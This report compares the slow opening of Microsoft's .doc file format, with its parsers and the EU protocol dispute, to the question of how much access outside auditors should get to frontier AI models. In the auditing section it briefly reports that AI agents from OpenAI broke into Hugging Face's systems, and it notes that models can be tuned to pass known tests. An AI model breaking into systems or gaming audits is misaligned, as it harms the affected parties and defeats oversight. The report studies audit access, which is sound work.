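# What the history of Microsoft's .doc format suggests about auditors' access to frontier AI models

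## Closed file formats, closed AI models and the question of access

A file format is the set of rules a program follows to lay out information as bytes in a file. For many years, Microsoft Word saved its documents in the .doc format. Microsoft kept the format's rules closed, then published part of them, withdrew that part, and released a full specification only in 2008. Meanwhile, programmers outside the company worked out the format themselves so that other software could open Word documents.

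The companies that build the most capable AI models keep them closed too. Customers send text to a model and get text back, while the model stays on the company's servers. Whether outside auditors should see more than that, and how much more, has recently become a practical question. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Auditors want deep access, and companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes this as an unresolved tug-of-war.

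The history of .doc may suggest something about giving auditors two things that AI developers now guard: their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the data from their internal tests. Writers on Word's file formats and writers on AI auditing do not discuss each other's work, so the comparison is this report's own and does not come from the works named here.

### Formats, specifications and parsers

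Excel, Microsoft's spreadsheet program, stores a date as a count of days from either 1 January 1900 or 1 January 1904. According to Microsoft's *Date systems in Excel*, 5 July 2011 is stored as 40729 under the 1900 system and 39267 under the 1904 system. A program that finds 40729 in a file and applies the 1904 system will show 6 July 2015. That is 1,462 days too late, but nothing will look wrong because it is a valid date.

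A parser is the part of a program that turns bytes back into the text, tables or numbers they stand for. A specification is a written description of a format, detailed enough for someone to build software that reads and writes it. It is hard to tell whether a specification is complete just by reading it. The Library of Congress' *Formats, Evaluation Factors, and Relationships*, a guide for people who preserve digital documents, mentions one practical test. The developers of the JPEG 2000 image format reportedly gave their specification to several programmers independently and asked each to write a working viewer from it alone.

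Excel's specification might well have failed such a test on dates. Joel on Software's *Why are the Microsoft Office file formats so complicated?* (2008), an essay that the programmer Joel Spolsky wrote the week after Microsoft published its formats, cites the entry for the date setting. According to the entry, the setting shows whether a file uses the 1904 date system. The entry does not explain what that system is, so a developer who did not already know would have to find out elsewhere.

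Word's .doc format is complicated. Microsoft describes it as a collection of records and structures for text, tables, fields, pictures and other content. Each file begins with a master record, the File Information Block, which refers to all the other data in the file. A parser starts there and follows its references to find each piece of text and compute its properties. The .doc extension also covers more than one format. The National Archives in Britain lists the Word 97 to 2003 format as the successor to a separate format for Word 6.0 and 95.

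To open a document faithfully, a rival word processor needs all of these rules and must also reproduce the behaviour behind them. Spolsky's example is a paragraph setting called "Keep With Next", which moves a paragraph to the next page if necessary to keep it with the one after it. A programmer might need a minute to write the code that reads this setting, and then weeks to change the rival program's page layout to obey it. Without that change, customers' old documents would open with page breaks in the wrong places. The format covers every option in Word, including old ones that hardly anyone uses, and Spolsky doubts that a rival could satisfy 80% of customers by supporting the most popular 20% of features. How much of the format an outsider has to know depends on the task, and someone who only wants to extract the text of a document needs far fewer rules.

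### What a frontier model consists of

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an AI model or system as "frontier" if it is general-purpose and at most a year behind the best in existence. These are typically large language models, which respond to text with text.

Such a model is a neural network. Its architecture specifies how many layers the network has and how each layer passes numbers to the next. Its weights are the learned numbers used in the calculation, and together with the architecture they determine what the model computes. When a user types a question, software converts it into numbers and runs these through the layers. The intermediate results are called activations. They are new for each question, while the weights change only if the developer trains the model further. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for every possible next fragment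 of text. Software turns the logits into probabilities, picks a fragment, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike activations, this text is in ordinary language that anyone could read, but developers often hide it from users or show only a summary.

Customers use more than the model itself. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that the British defence institute RUSI published with Google's support, distinguishes the model, meaning the trained network, from the system built by adding a user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. One model can be part of several systems that carry different risks. A model is closed if outsiders can reach it only through such interfaces, and open-weight if the developer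 lets anyone download the weights.

A developer holds a good deal of material besides the finished model. This includes checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights saved during training, as well as the training data and records of how staff selected and filtered it. The developer also holds internal evaluation data, which consists of test results, transcripts of test runs, monitoring records and incident logs. Brundage and colleagues list the material that may underlie a single published test score, including the test questions, prompts, scoring rules and logs of what the model wrote.

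A developer can disclose this last kind of material at very different levels of detail, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale. At the lowest level, the company gives little more than yes-or-no assurances about its internal tests. Further up, it describes its methods and sample sizes. At the highest level, it provides full reports and transcripts of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour.

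### What auditors look for and how much they can see

Here, an auditor is a person or body outside the developer that checks claims about a model or the developer's practices. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures or describes what a model or company is like, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. The claim might be a figure for the computing power used in training or a statement about how well a safeguard works.

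Much current evaluation tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. Hurel and colleagues add tests of a model's tendencies, including deception and sabotage, and of whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to bypass them. All of these tests can err in either direction. Charnock and colleagues call it a false negative when evaluators miss a dangerous capability, and a false positive when they overestimate what the model can do.

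Audits can easily produce false negatives. If a model fails to answer a question about a dangerous pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but be withholding it because its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's text) rules out the subject. An auditor may be unable to tell which from the answer alone. If the developer discloses the system prompt, the auditor can at least check whether it contains such an instruction.

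The usual terms for an auditor's level of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies them to AI. With black-box access, an auditor sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as output probabilities or selected activations. White-box access adds all the internals, including the weights, so an auditor can trace how the model arrives at an answer or search mathematically for inputs that make it misbehave.

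Writers define these levels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (training a model further on chosen data) as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count its ordinary form as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues put raw chains of thought under black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues put them under grey-box. Both Brundage and Hurel include training data in white-box access. Casper and colleagues instead place data, source code, documentation and the findings of internal tests in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. This seems the better choice, because an auditor could have a model's weights but know nothing of the developer's own test results, or the reverse. Because the definitions vary, a company that says its auditor had grey-box access discloses rather little unless it also lists what the auditor saw.

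Researchers and companies also disagree about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because a system's outputs are concrete evidence about it. It also notes that greater access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, which partly explains why companies are wary of it. Casper and colleagues think black-box testing falls well short. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of, and a developer that knows the test in advance can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. Google took the opposite position in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act. It maintained that methods such as checking inputs against outputs would always verify a system's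 performance better than direct access to source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

### Four things an outsider may have

For both the programmers who wanted to read Word files and the auditors who want to examine AI models, "access" covers four things: having the object itself, a description of it, a working copy to test against, and the right to publish findings.

| | The .doc format | A frontier AI model |
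|---|---|---|
| The object itself | Files that Word has saved | The weights |
| A description of it | The specification | Documents on architecture and training; internal evaluation data |
| A working copy to test against | A copy of Word, which shows how a file ought to look | A running model that accepts the auditor's own inputs |
| The right to publish | Freedom to release the findings, or a parser built on them | Freedom to report the findings without the developer's consent |

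Someone can have any of the four without the others. A person who received a Word document by email had the object, and a licence for Word supplied the working copy, but neither came with a description of the format. A paying customer of a closed AI model has a working copy of a sort, the public system with its filters in place, but not the weights. Auditors can be worse off than customers in some respects. In 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues recount that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from the researchers' report.

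The two columns of the table do not match perfectly. A specification sets rules for every file in the format, whereas internal evaluation data records how a model behaved on particular occasions, under conditions the developer chose. The data is a weaker kind of description, though it may be the only one that bears directly on whether the model is dangerous.

A programmer who is unsure whether a parser reads a .doc file correctly can open the same file in Word and compare the results. For this purpose, whatever Word shows is correct. An auditor can observe how a running model behaves but has no such reference to compare it with. The auditor has to decide on other grounds whether the behaviour is acceptable and whether the model would behave the same way outside the test.

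Publication also matters more for an auditor than for a programmer who worked out part of the .doc format. The programmer could keep the results private and still use them to open documents. An outside audit is largely meant for customers, governments and the public to rely on, and they can hardly do that if only the auditor and the company see the findings.

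## What Microsoft disclosed about its formats, when and on what terms

Microsoft wrote a description of Word's file format long before it let the public read one. One version, titled "Microsoft Word 6.0 Binary File Format", is marked "Microsoft Confidential" (Microsoft, 1994). Its revision history starts on 9 January 1989, the year Word for Windows first came out. Staff corrected the document in 1990 and updated it for Word 2.0 in 1991 and for Word 6.0 in late 1993. By then it was more than a hundred pages long and included the layout of each record and step-by-step procedures for tasks such as finding a character's formatting. A copy later appeared on a public website, with a reviewer's name still in the table of contents. It is unclear whether Microsoft ever meant outsiders to have it.

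### The Word 97 specification, 1997 to 1999

In 1997 Microsoft published specifications for its Office 97 formats under a restrictive licence. In a support article last reviewed that December, *How to Obtain the Word Binary File Format (BFF)* (1997), Microsoft directed programmers to the Microsoft Developer Network (MSDN), where subscribers could get the Word 97 format online. It also offered the format of the East Asian edition of Word 6.0 and 95 by email. Formats for earlier versions, including Word for MS-DOS, were "no longer available", which suggests Microsoft had once supplied them. Microsoft provided the emailed documentation as is, without support, and nobody read questions sent to the address.

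Outsiders soon copied the Word 97 specification from the MSDN library (Microsoft, 1998). One web version dates from June 1998. It left out two sections at first, but its maker added the definitions in August and the document properties in December.

Microsoft removed the specifications from its website in 1999. Its reasons are unclear, and copies stayed in circulation. Carpenter (2005), in *Format Background Document*, tried to find out what an archive at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could learn about the Word files it held. The only public documentation seemed to be an unofficial copy of the Word 97 specification on a third-party site. Carpenter could not tell how much the format had changed between Word 97 and Word 2003.

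The .doc format changed somewhat after Word 97. The specification that Microsoft eventually published includes structures added in Word 2000, 2002 and 2003, among them new records for comments and styles. The 1997 text described none of these. The withdrawal therefore left outsiders with an increasingly outdated description, though it did little to keep the Word 97 format secret.

### Supply on request

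Some organisations could still get the official documentation. Microsoft's undated support article *Office Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, probably from 2003 to 2006, lists three licensing programmes for the .doc, .xls and .ppt formats. Government customers could use the documentation for certain internal, non-commercial purposes. Other qualified customers could use it to build software for their own use, and qualified software developers could use it in commercial products.

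Applicants first had to confirm that Microsoft's programming interfaces and its documented exchange formats, such as Rich Text Format, did not meet their needs. The two programmes for customers and developers also required that the resulting software "complement Microsoft Office". The maker of a rival word processor would have struggled to qualify under that wording. A researcher who was neither a customer nor a developer had no obvious programme to apply to.

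The terms became much more generous in 2006. According to Microsoft's *Mapping documents in the binary format* (2008), anyone could get the documentation royalty-free by sending an email. By January 2008 hundreds of companies had it, including IBM and Sun, which both backed rival office software. In a later version of its support article, Microsoft promised not to sue anyone who implemented all or part of the specifications in their products. It no longer forbade using them to build a competing product, and it expressly allowed using them for analysis and forensic reference.

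This still fell short of open publication, since Microsoft later acknowledged that companies had needed to make a contractual commitment to get the documentation. Some developers also seem to have learned of the offer late. wictorwilen.se's *Royalty-free specifications for Microsoft Office binary file formats*, a September 2007 post, described it as surprising news. Its author had sometimes avoided the Word format by saving compressed web pages with names ending in .doc.

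### The specification of February 2008

On 15 February 2008 Microsoft put the specification on its website for anyone to download. Jones (2008) announced the release in *Binary Documentation (.doc, .xls, .ppt) and Translator Project Site are now live*. The release also covered Excel, PowerPoint and the drawing format that the Office programs share. Another Microsoft employee wrote that rival programs could now read and write these files "exactly as they were intended".

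The Word specification, Microsoft (2007), runs to 210 pages and covers Word 97 to Word 2007. Readers could copy it, use it to make derivative works and pass on unmodified copies. For patents they had to rely on the Open Specification Promise, first published in September 2006. It commits Microsoft not to assert certain patents against software that implements a listed specification, but only for the parts that conform to it. If a program follows the specification when reading tables but not when reading pictures, the promise covers only its handling of tables.

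Microsoft's lawyers treat such a promise as a covenant not to sue rather than a licence. Readers of Microsoft's January announcement disagreed about what that meant for free software. One argued that the promise was personal to each developer, who could not pass the protection on to users. Another replied that users would receive the same promise directly from Microsoft. A third pointed out that the promise applied to existing versions of each specification, so Microsoft had made no commitment about later ones.

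The release also had gaps. Modern Software Experience (2008) noted that it omitted every version of Word before 97 and the formats of Access, Outlook, Publisher and Visio. A reader who commented on Jones found no description of the encryption used for protected documents. The same reader pointed out that the format for macros, the small programs a document can contain, was missing, even though Microsoft had offered it to companies under the earlier request scheme.

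A developer also needed several documents at once. The Word specification refers readers to other documents for drawings and for the compound file, the container in which Word stores its data. Joel on Software describes a similar arrangement for Excel, where readers of the 349-page specification also need a nine-page document to understand the container. Microsoft published these supporting documents too, but it did not guarantee that the Word specification would remain accurate after it was written.

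The same reader suspected that Microsoft had released its internal notes, with their typing errors, after extending them for each new version of Office. The surviving texts support the view that the document grew by additions. The 1994, 1998 and 2008 versions all use the image of a "bucket or bin" to explain one kind of index, and whole definitions recur with small changes. The 2008 text still contains a remark about how Word 6.0 stored character formatting.

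If so, Microsoft did not need to write a specification from scratch to publish one, because it had kept most of this material up to date for its own programmers for nineteen years. Those programmers could look at Word's source code whenever the notes were unclear, as the commenter observed, but outsiders could not. An AI developer's internal test reports may also be unclear to outsiders if staff write them for colleagues who already know how the tests worked.

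### The fuller specification, from June 2008

Four months later, Microsoft issued a much more thorough specification, [MS-DOC]. Microsoft's *Word (.doc) Binary File Format* dates the first release to 27 June 2008. Microsoft announced it three days later, said the new documentation for all its binary formats ran to 5,000 pages, and opened online forums where developers could ask about details (Microsoft 2008).

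The May 2024 edition of this documentation goes well beyond the February release. It has entries for 357 basic types of structure and more than forty pages of worked examples that trace actual bytes from a file. It also describes three methods of encrypting or obscuring a document and, in an appendix, how Microsoft's products behave. One early reader of the February specification complained that it lacked the Word 2007 additions to two central records, the File Information Block and the document properties. The later specification has an entry for each.

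Developers may now include portions of the text in their products and documentation, whereas the February notice allowed them to distribute only complete, unmodified copies. Microsoft also states that it claims no trade secrets in the documentation. It still grants no patent licence through the document, so developers depend on the Open Specification Promise, another published promise or a separate licence for patent rights.

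The August 2024 edition of Microsoft's specification, *Word (.doc) Binary File Format* (2024), has 578 pages. Between January 2012 and April 2024, Microsoft recorded nine revisions that "significantly changed" the technical content. Some of these changes must reflect newer versions of Word, since the specification has sections for properties added in 2010 and 2013. But a document that needed major changes sixteen years after its first release was probably incomplete at the start.

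People used the published specifications for purposes that had little to do with competing against Word. In *How to parse the .doc file format* (2008), Microsoft's security staff recommended the February documents to makers of antivirus software, who need to examine a file's structure to detect malicious content. Archivists wanted protection in case Microsoft withdrew the specifications again. The Library of Congress keeps its own downloadable copies with Microsoft's permission, and its *Specifications for Digital Formats* gives permanent access as the aim.

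The British National Archives' record for the format, *Microsoft Word Document*, is out of date. It still describes the structure as undisclosed and relies mainly on documentation by outside programmers. It also describes the format as unchanged from Word 97 to Word 2003, which the published specification contradicts.

### How long the format was closed

Microsoft has used the .doc extension since 1983 for several formats with different disclosure histories. MSDN subscribers could read an official description of the format introduced with Word 97 from 1997 to 1999. Microsoft then offered no official public copy for about nine years, until it published the lasting specification in 2008, though anyone could request a copy for roughly the last two of those years. "Closed for most of a decade" would therefore describe this format more accurately than "closed for decades".

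The phrase suits the older formats better, because the 2008 release left them out. Even for those it needs some qualification, since Microsoft had apparently supplied descriptions of some of them before December 1997, and its confidential document on Word 6.0 had leaked.

Between 1999 and 2006, anyone who wanted to read the documentation generally needed Microsoft's approval, and Microsoft decided which uses were acceptable. Readers who commented on Microsoft's January 2008 announcement gave two conflicting accounts, neither of which fits these dates well. One complained that the company had refused for more than a decade to document the formats. As he or she remembered it, Microsoft's excuse was that the formats followed Office's internal data structures so closely that describing them would reveal how the programs worked. Another replied that the documentation had been freely available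 since Office 97 to anyone who asked.

The excuse may have some merit, if Microsoft did make it. The specification published in February 2008 often refers to a structure by the name of Word's internal version, though the two can differ slightly, according to its opening note. Describing the file therefore revealed part of the program's design. But Microsoft still published the description, so this connection did not make disclosure impossible, even if disclosure had drawbacks for Microsoft.

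### Why Microsoft published

Microsoft's only stated reason for the February release was to address comments on Open XML, the family of formats that includes .docx, which it was trying to have accepted as an international standard. Ecma International, an industry standards body, had submitted the draft, which failed to win enough votes in September 2007. In their comments, some national standards bodies asked about access to documentation for the older formats. Microsoft understood their main concern to be the extra steps needed to get it, so it stopped requiring people to request it by email.

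Ecma told the national bodies that documenting the old formats was outside the scope of the new standard, but that Microsoft would post the documentation anyway and start an open-source project to translate old files into Open XML. Microsoft set itself a deadline of 15 February for both. Datamation noted at the time that a key meeting on the standard was approaching, and several readers of Microsoft's blog saw the release as a tactic to win votes. Microsoft said the national bodies' comments prompted the change, which partly supports that reading but doesn't establish that votes were the main motive. The standard won approval that April.

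Competition complaints are a plausible cause, though the evidence for the February release is only circumstantial. In 2006 the European Committee for Interoperable Systems, a trade group, complained to the European Commission that Microsoft was withholding information about several products, including Office. The Commission announced an investigation on 14 January 2008. In its blog post two days later, Microsoft said it had decided the week before to publish, so the announcement cannot have prompted the decision. Microsoft had known about the complaint for almost two years, though, and the complaint might have prompted it.

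The record on the fuller documentation of June is clearer. In its readme, Microsoft linked these files to four "interoperability principles" it had announced on 21 February, including open connections to its products and data portability. Brad Smith, then Microsoft's general counsel, said the principles were part of its efforts to meet obligations set out in a September 2007 European court judgment. That judgment was about server software, but Microsoft's response also covered Office files.

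Another possible explanation, though mostly inference, is that secrecy about .doc protected less of Microsoft's business once new documents used a published format. Cover Pages' *Microsoft Announces Adoption of XML for Default File Formats in 'Office 12'* (2005) reported that Microsoft had already decided to move its customers to new formats. The timing fits, since it was in 2006, shortly before Office 2007 went on sale, that Microsoft began supplying the .doc documentation to anyone who asked. But a huge number of existing documents still used .doc, so a rival would have gained a good deal from being able to open them properly.

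Customers also cared about those documents. In June 2006 a reader of *Interoperability by design* (Brian, 2006), a post on a Microsoft employee's blog, repeated another reader's unanswered question about why Microsoft, if it truly wanted programs to work together, did not document .doc and open up the "billions of documents" that already existed. In *Introducing the Office (2007) Open XML File Formats*, Microsoft attributed the move towards open formats partly to corporate customers, who had begun to see business value in them. This was an argument for the new formats, so it shows only that customer pressure was a likely influence on how Microsoft treated the old ones.

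### The European case over server protocols

The judgment that Smith referred to came out of a long dispute between Microsoft and the European Commission. The dispute was about protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages, rather than the .doc format. Windows PCs and servers on an office network used these protocols to sign users in, share files and send documents to printers. A rival company's server had to follow them closely to work well with its customers' Windows machines.

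Sun asked Microsoft for information about the protocols in 1998. Microsoft refused, and Sun complained to the Commission that December. On 24 March 2004, the Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position by withholding the information and by tying its media player to Windows. It fined Microsoft €497 million and gave it 120 days to offer rivals complete and accurate documentation on reasonable terms. The Commission did not demand source code because it thought rivals could build compatible products without it.

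Once Microsoft had produced the documentation, the dispute was about whether anyone could use it. In October 2005 the Commission appointed a monitoring trustee, the British computer scientist Neil Barrett, from a list of candidates Microsoft had proposed. Barrett and his technical advisers assessed whether programmers could build working software from the documents. He reported that a team attempting a real project would be unable to proceed, and called the documentation "totally unfit at this stage for its intended purpose". The Commission had already threatened fines of up to €2 million a day, and it issued formal objections in December.

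Microsoft responded on 25 January 2006 by offering companies that licensed the protocols access to the Windows source code for all the server technologies covered by the 2004 decision. Under a reference licence, they would be able to read the code but not copy it into their own products. Smith called the source code the "ultimate documentation" of these technologies. He maintained that Microsoft already complied with the decision and said the offer was meant to settle any remaining doubts about the documents. Microsoft also pointed to the 12,000 pages it had written and the 500 hours of technical support it was offering licensees.

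The Commission replied that source code did not replace usable documentation. Neelie Kroes, the commissioner for competition, said that source code was not normally the ultimate documentation of anything, which was why programmers had to write documentation to accompany it. Someone who reads a server's code has to work out which parts other machines depend on and which just reflect how Microsoft wrote the program. Programmers who had read the code would also risk accusations of copying when they wrote their own. An AI auditor who received a model's weights without any record of how the developer trained and tested it could likewise have a great deal more material but little help in interpreting it.

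In February 2006 Microsoft submitted reports from computer science professors who concluded that its documentation met current industry standards. The following month the Commission released an assessment in which TAEUS, a technical consultancy, found the material entirely inadequate and accused its writers of maximising the page count while minimising useful information. The two sides seem to have applied different tests, as documentation can be as good as what other companies produce and still not do the job a regulator has ordered it to do.

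In July 2006 the Commission fined Microsoft a further €280.5 million, or €1.5 million for each day from 16 December 2005 to 20 June 2006. By then Microsoft had about 300 people working on new documentation, which it was delivering in instalments. The threat of daily fines and a trustee who could explain what was missing probably both contributed, though their effects are hard to separate.

Microsoft had also challenged the 2004 decision in court. On 17 September 2007 the European Court of First Instance upheld most of it, including the finding on protocols, but annulled part of the arrangement for the trustee. The Commission had wanted the trustee to have independent access to Microsoft's documents, premises, employees and source code. The court ruled that the Commission could not hand its own powers of investigation to a private individual in this way, or make Microsoft pay the trustee's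 costs. AI auditors now ask for several of the same kinds of access, and a regulator that wants them to have it needs a sound legal basis for granting it.

Price remained an obstacle after the documents improved. In October 2007 Microsoft agreed to provide the protocol information for a single payment of €10,000, with patent licences available separately. The Commission fined Microsoft €899 million in February 2008 for charging unreasonable royalties before that agreement, and a court reduced the fine to €860 million in 2012.

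### How much one company's history can show

Microsoft is a single case, remembered largely because of its disputes, so it cannot show how often companies withdraw technical information or how often outside pressure leads them to publish it. It does show that a company can have a usable description for years before outsiders get it, and that a company that publishes voluntarily can later change its mind. Microsoft also produced thousands of pages of documentation that an independent expert considered unfit for use.

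The protocol documentation may well have improved because a regulator tested it and imposed fines. But the .doc specification also improved greatly between February and June 2008, and the published record mentions no formal test of it. Microsoft was under several kinds of pressure by then, so it is hard to tell which of them led to the improvements.

The .doc case is least useful for judging how much harm disclosure might do. By 2008 Microsoft had already moved new documents to another format, and a description of .doc gave readers some help in attacking or defending Word but no other dangerous capability. A developer asked to hand over the weights of its best current model has more to lose commercially, and misuse of a stolen copy could hurt people who had no part in the decision. Publication did Microsoft no obvious damage, but for these reasons that is poor evidence that an AI developer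 would fare as well.

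## How outsiders worked out the .doc format

Programmers outside Microsoft were reading Word documents long before the full specification came out in 2008. Schwartz (1997), in *LAOLA Binary Structures*, offered free tools for Word 6 and Word 95 files that could show a document's text, decode its macros and produce a rudimentary web page. Elser, the tool for Word files, used no specification, according to wvWare's *Information about the MS Office File Formats*. The wvWare programmers, who made a later converter, had a faulty copy of the Word 97 specification and had to work out the rest themselves.

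### From the container to the text

A .doc file is a small file system inside a single file. This container, the compound file, has "storages" that act like folders and "streams" that act like files. A stream's sectors can lie anywhere in the file, so a parser must first put the streams back together. Carpenter recorded the eight bytes that begin every compound file, but these identify only the container. Excel and PowerPoint use it too, and so does Thumbs.db, where Windows keeps thumbnails, according to Forensics Wiki's *Ole compound file*.

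One stream, always named WordDocument, contains the text. It starts with the File Information Block, and a long series of paired numbers begins 154 bytes into that block. Each pair gives a position and then a size, and together the pairs locate almost everything else in the document. Most of the pairs refer to a second stream, which Word names either 0Table or 1Table. Some files contain both. A bit near the start of the block shows which one to use, and Microsoft requires parsers to ignore the other.

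The text in a .doc file is often out of order. In his Joel on Software essay, Spolsky explains that saving a long document in full took about thirty seconds on the hard drives of the time. Word's Fast Save feature cut this to about one second for fourteen out of fifteen saves by adding only the latest changes to the end of the file. A sentence typed at the top of page one could therefore end up last in the file, and deleted text could still be there. To recover the reading order, a parser needs the piece table, which records where Word stored the characters for each stretch of the document.

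### A piece table in numbers

Word numbers the characters of a document from zero. A piece table starts with a list of character positions, four bytes each, that mark where the pieces begin. The list has one extra entry for the end of the last piece. After it comes a descriptor for each piece, and Microsoft's *PlcPcd* gives the length of a descriptor as eight bytes. The number of pieces is therefore:

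(size of the table in bytes − 4) ÷ (4 + 8)

A 28-byte table has (28 − 4) ÷ 12 = 2 pieces. Its three positions take up 12 bytes and its two descriptors take up 16.

The same arithmetic helps to test a guess. Someone who guessed that descriptors were six bytes long would calculate 2.4 pieces for this table and know that something was wrong. But a guess of four bytes would give exactly three pieces, so ruling it out would require other evidence.

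Each descriptor includes a four-byte number for the location of its piece. Suppose this number is 0x40001000, where 0x marks hexadecimal (base 16). Read as an ordinary number, it is more than a billion, far beyond the end of most documents. Microsoft's *FcCompressed* specifies that only the lowest 30 bits give the location and that the next bit is a flag. Here the lowest 30 bits hold 0x1000, or 4,096. The flag is on, which means that each character takes up one byte and that the parser must halve the location, so the text starts at byte 2,048 of the WordDocument stream. If the flag were off, each character would take up two bytes and the text would start at byte 4,096.

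Microsoft's *Example of a Clx* works through a real file that contains the words "Hello World." The file's piece table is 40 bytes long, so it has three pieces.

| Characters | Stored location | Flag | Actual first byte | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 3,106 | Off | 3,106 | "Hello" and a space, two bytes per character |
| 6 to 12 | 2,048 | On | 1,024 | "World." and a paragraph mark, one byte per character |
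| 13 | 2,062 | On | 1,031 | A final paragraph mark |

"World" comes before "Hello" in the stream, so a program that read the bytes in order would get the words the wrong way round. Microsoft's *Retrieving Text* sets out the correct procedure. To find character 8, a parser looks for the last piece that starts at or before that position. This is the second piece, which starts at character 6 and byte 1,024. Character 8 is two places further on, at byte 1,026, where the file has an "r".

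### How Word stores formatting

Word starts from default formatting and records only the differences. Each difference is a two-byte code for a property, followed by its new value. The code for bold type is 0x0835. Some of its bits mark it as a property of characters rather than paragraphs or tables, and others give the size of the value that follows. Word stores the lower byte of a number first, so an instruction to turn bold on appears in the file as the bytes 35 08 01.

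Microsoft's *Direct Character Formatting* explains how to find the differences that apply to a particular character. The parser first uses the piece table to find the character's byte position in the stream. It looks up that position in an index, which leads to a 512-byte page elsewhere in the same stream. The page divides the text into runs of identical formatting and lists the differences for each run. The parser then adds any changes in the piece's descriptor. The document's styles can also affect the character, and they need a separate procedure.

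Each lookup depends on the one before, so a parser that misreads the piece table will also get the formatting wrong, even if the rest of its code is correct.

### Comparing saved files

Someone with a copy of Word can work out much of the .doc format without any documentation. The basic method is to save a document, change one thing, save it again under another name and compare the two files byte by byte. If the only change was to make a word bold, and the bytes 35 08 01 appear only in the second file, those bytes probably have something to do with bold type.

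Other bytes will have changed too. Word may update the dates it stores about the document, and a longer list of formatting can push later data to new positions, which changes the numbers in the File Information Block. Saving the same document twice without editing it reveals some of these unrelated changes. It also helps to use tiny documents and to switch off Fast Save so that Word rewrites the whole file. Joel on Software similarly recommended that programmers who had to produce Excel files find a very old version of Excel, save a file with only the features they needed, and see which records it contained.

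A comparison produces only a guess, but the programmer could test it by changing the 01 to 00 and reopening the file in Word to see whether the word is still bold. Writing a complete file is a harder test, because Word has to accept all of it. Apache POI, a free software project for reading and writing Microsoft's formats, made this the first milestone of its Word component. The 2003 plan in the project's *HWPF* was to read a simply formatted document and write it back out so that Word 97 or 2000 could display the result.

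Documents that a parser could not handle were also useful. MSWordView's *A Word 8 converter for Unix*, a page from autumn 1998, let people upload their own files to a web demonstration. The developer warned them not to submit anything private, because he would read files that failed to convert and use them to extend the program. Users' documents were likely to contain combinations of features he would not have thought to test.

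He also learned from other people's code. He wrote that earlier converters were "almost magical" in how far they had got without Microsoft's specification, and that their code had been "terribly useful in figuring out some things". At first, his program relied on Schwartz's software to take the compound file apart. The projects' web pages describe results more fully than methods, so it is hard to tell how much each developer learned from comparing files and how much from shared code or Microsoft's documents.

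### What the projects could and could not read

Caolán McNamara wrote MSWordView by following the Word 97 specification, which subscribers could still get from Microsoft at the time. By late October 1998 the program could turn a Word 97 document into a web page with its tables, lists, footnotes, headers and some of its pictures. It also handled fast-saved files. It could not convert equations or drawings made in Office, and it reproduced indentation poorly. Its page numbers were unreliable because it counted only page breaks that users had inserted manually.

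McNamara renamed the program wv because the old name was too similar to a Microsoft product's. The project's home page, wvWare, lists support for Word 6, 95, 97 and 2000, and for converting Word 2 documents to plain text. Dom Lachowicz took over as maintainer in August 2000.

According to wvWare, the specification was hard to read and often incomplete, and some of its fields were wrong, but there was "nothing better available". Fast-saved files were particularly difficult. Two other free converters, word2x and catdoc, did not support them. McNamara believed that wv handled them correctly, though in wvWare's *The wv library itself* he called the fast-save format "monstrous" and said he had no idea why Microsoft had created it. Spolsky's explanation about slow hard drives came years later, so McNamara had evidently decoded the structure without knowing what it was for.

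AbiWord, a free word processor, used wv to import Word documents. wv's developers eventually advised people to use AbiWord instead of wv's own conversion tools, because AbiWord's output was much more faithful to the original documents. They thought wv's design made some features, such as tables of contents, impossible. Both programs used the same parser, so the difference probably came from what each could do with the parsed information.

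Antiword was a more modest program, meant mainly to turn Word documents into plain text or printable pages. Its manual, to which van Os, Smith and Keesan contributed, describes it as "far from complete". Antiword left out many images and misplaced some of the others.

Apache POI's Word component had plenty of potential users but too few developers. Ryan Ackley had worked on a document management system for NASA, where an analysis found that 95% of several hundred thousand documents were .doc files. As he recalled in *The Word file format as a career* (2007), he began writing a Java library for them in his spare time, hoping to sell it. He later donated it to POI. Andrew Oliver had started POI in 2001 to work with Excel files, after the price of a commercial tool rose from about $300 to about $10,000. The plan for 2003 allowed about five weeks after the first milestone to add lists and tables,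 and roughly two more for headers and footnotes. But the Word component "never really took off", in Ackley's words, and after he left, Apache POI described it as an orphan and asked for someone to take it over.

Companies did some of the best early work. In 1998 McNamara thought the converter in Corel's word processor for Linux made a few mistakes but preserved formatting "very very well", unlike his own program. He also thought well of StarDivision's word processor. Sun bought StarDivision and later released the program's code as OpenOffice, so anyone can inspect its parser for the piece table, which includes the file *WW8Clx.hxx*.

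All these assessments came from developers judging their own programs or competing ones. None included a measurement, such as the percentage of test documents a program converted without error. The evidence shows that outsiders could recover text and a good deal of formatting by the late 1990s, but not how often they converted a whole document correctly.

### Archives that relied on outsiders' documentation

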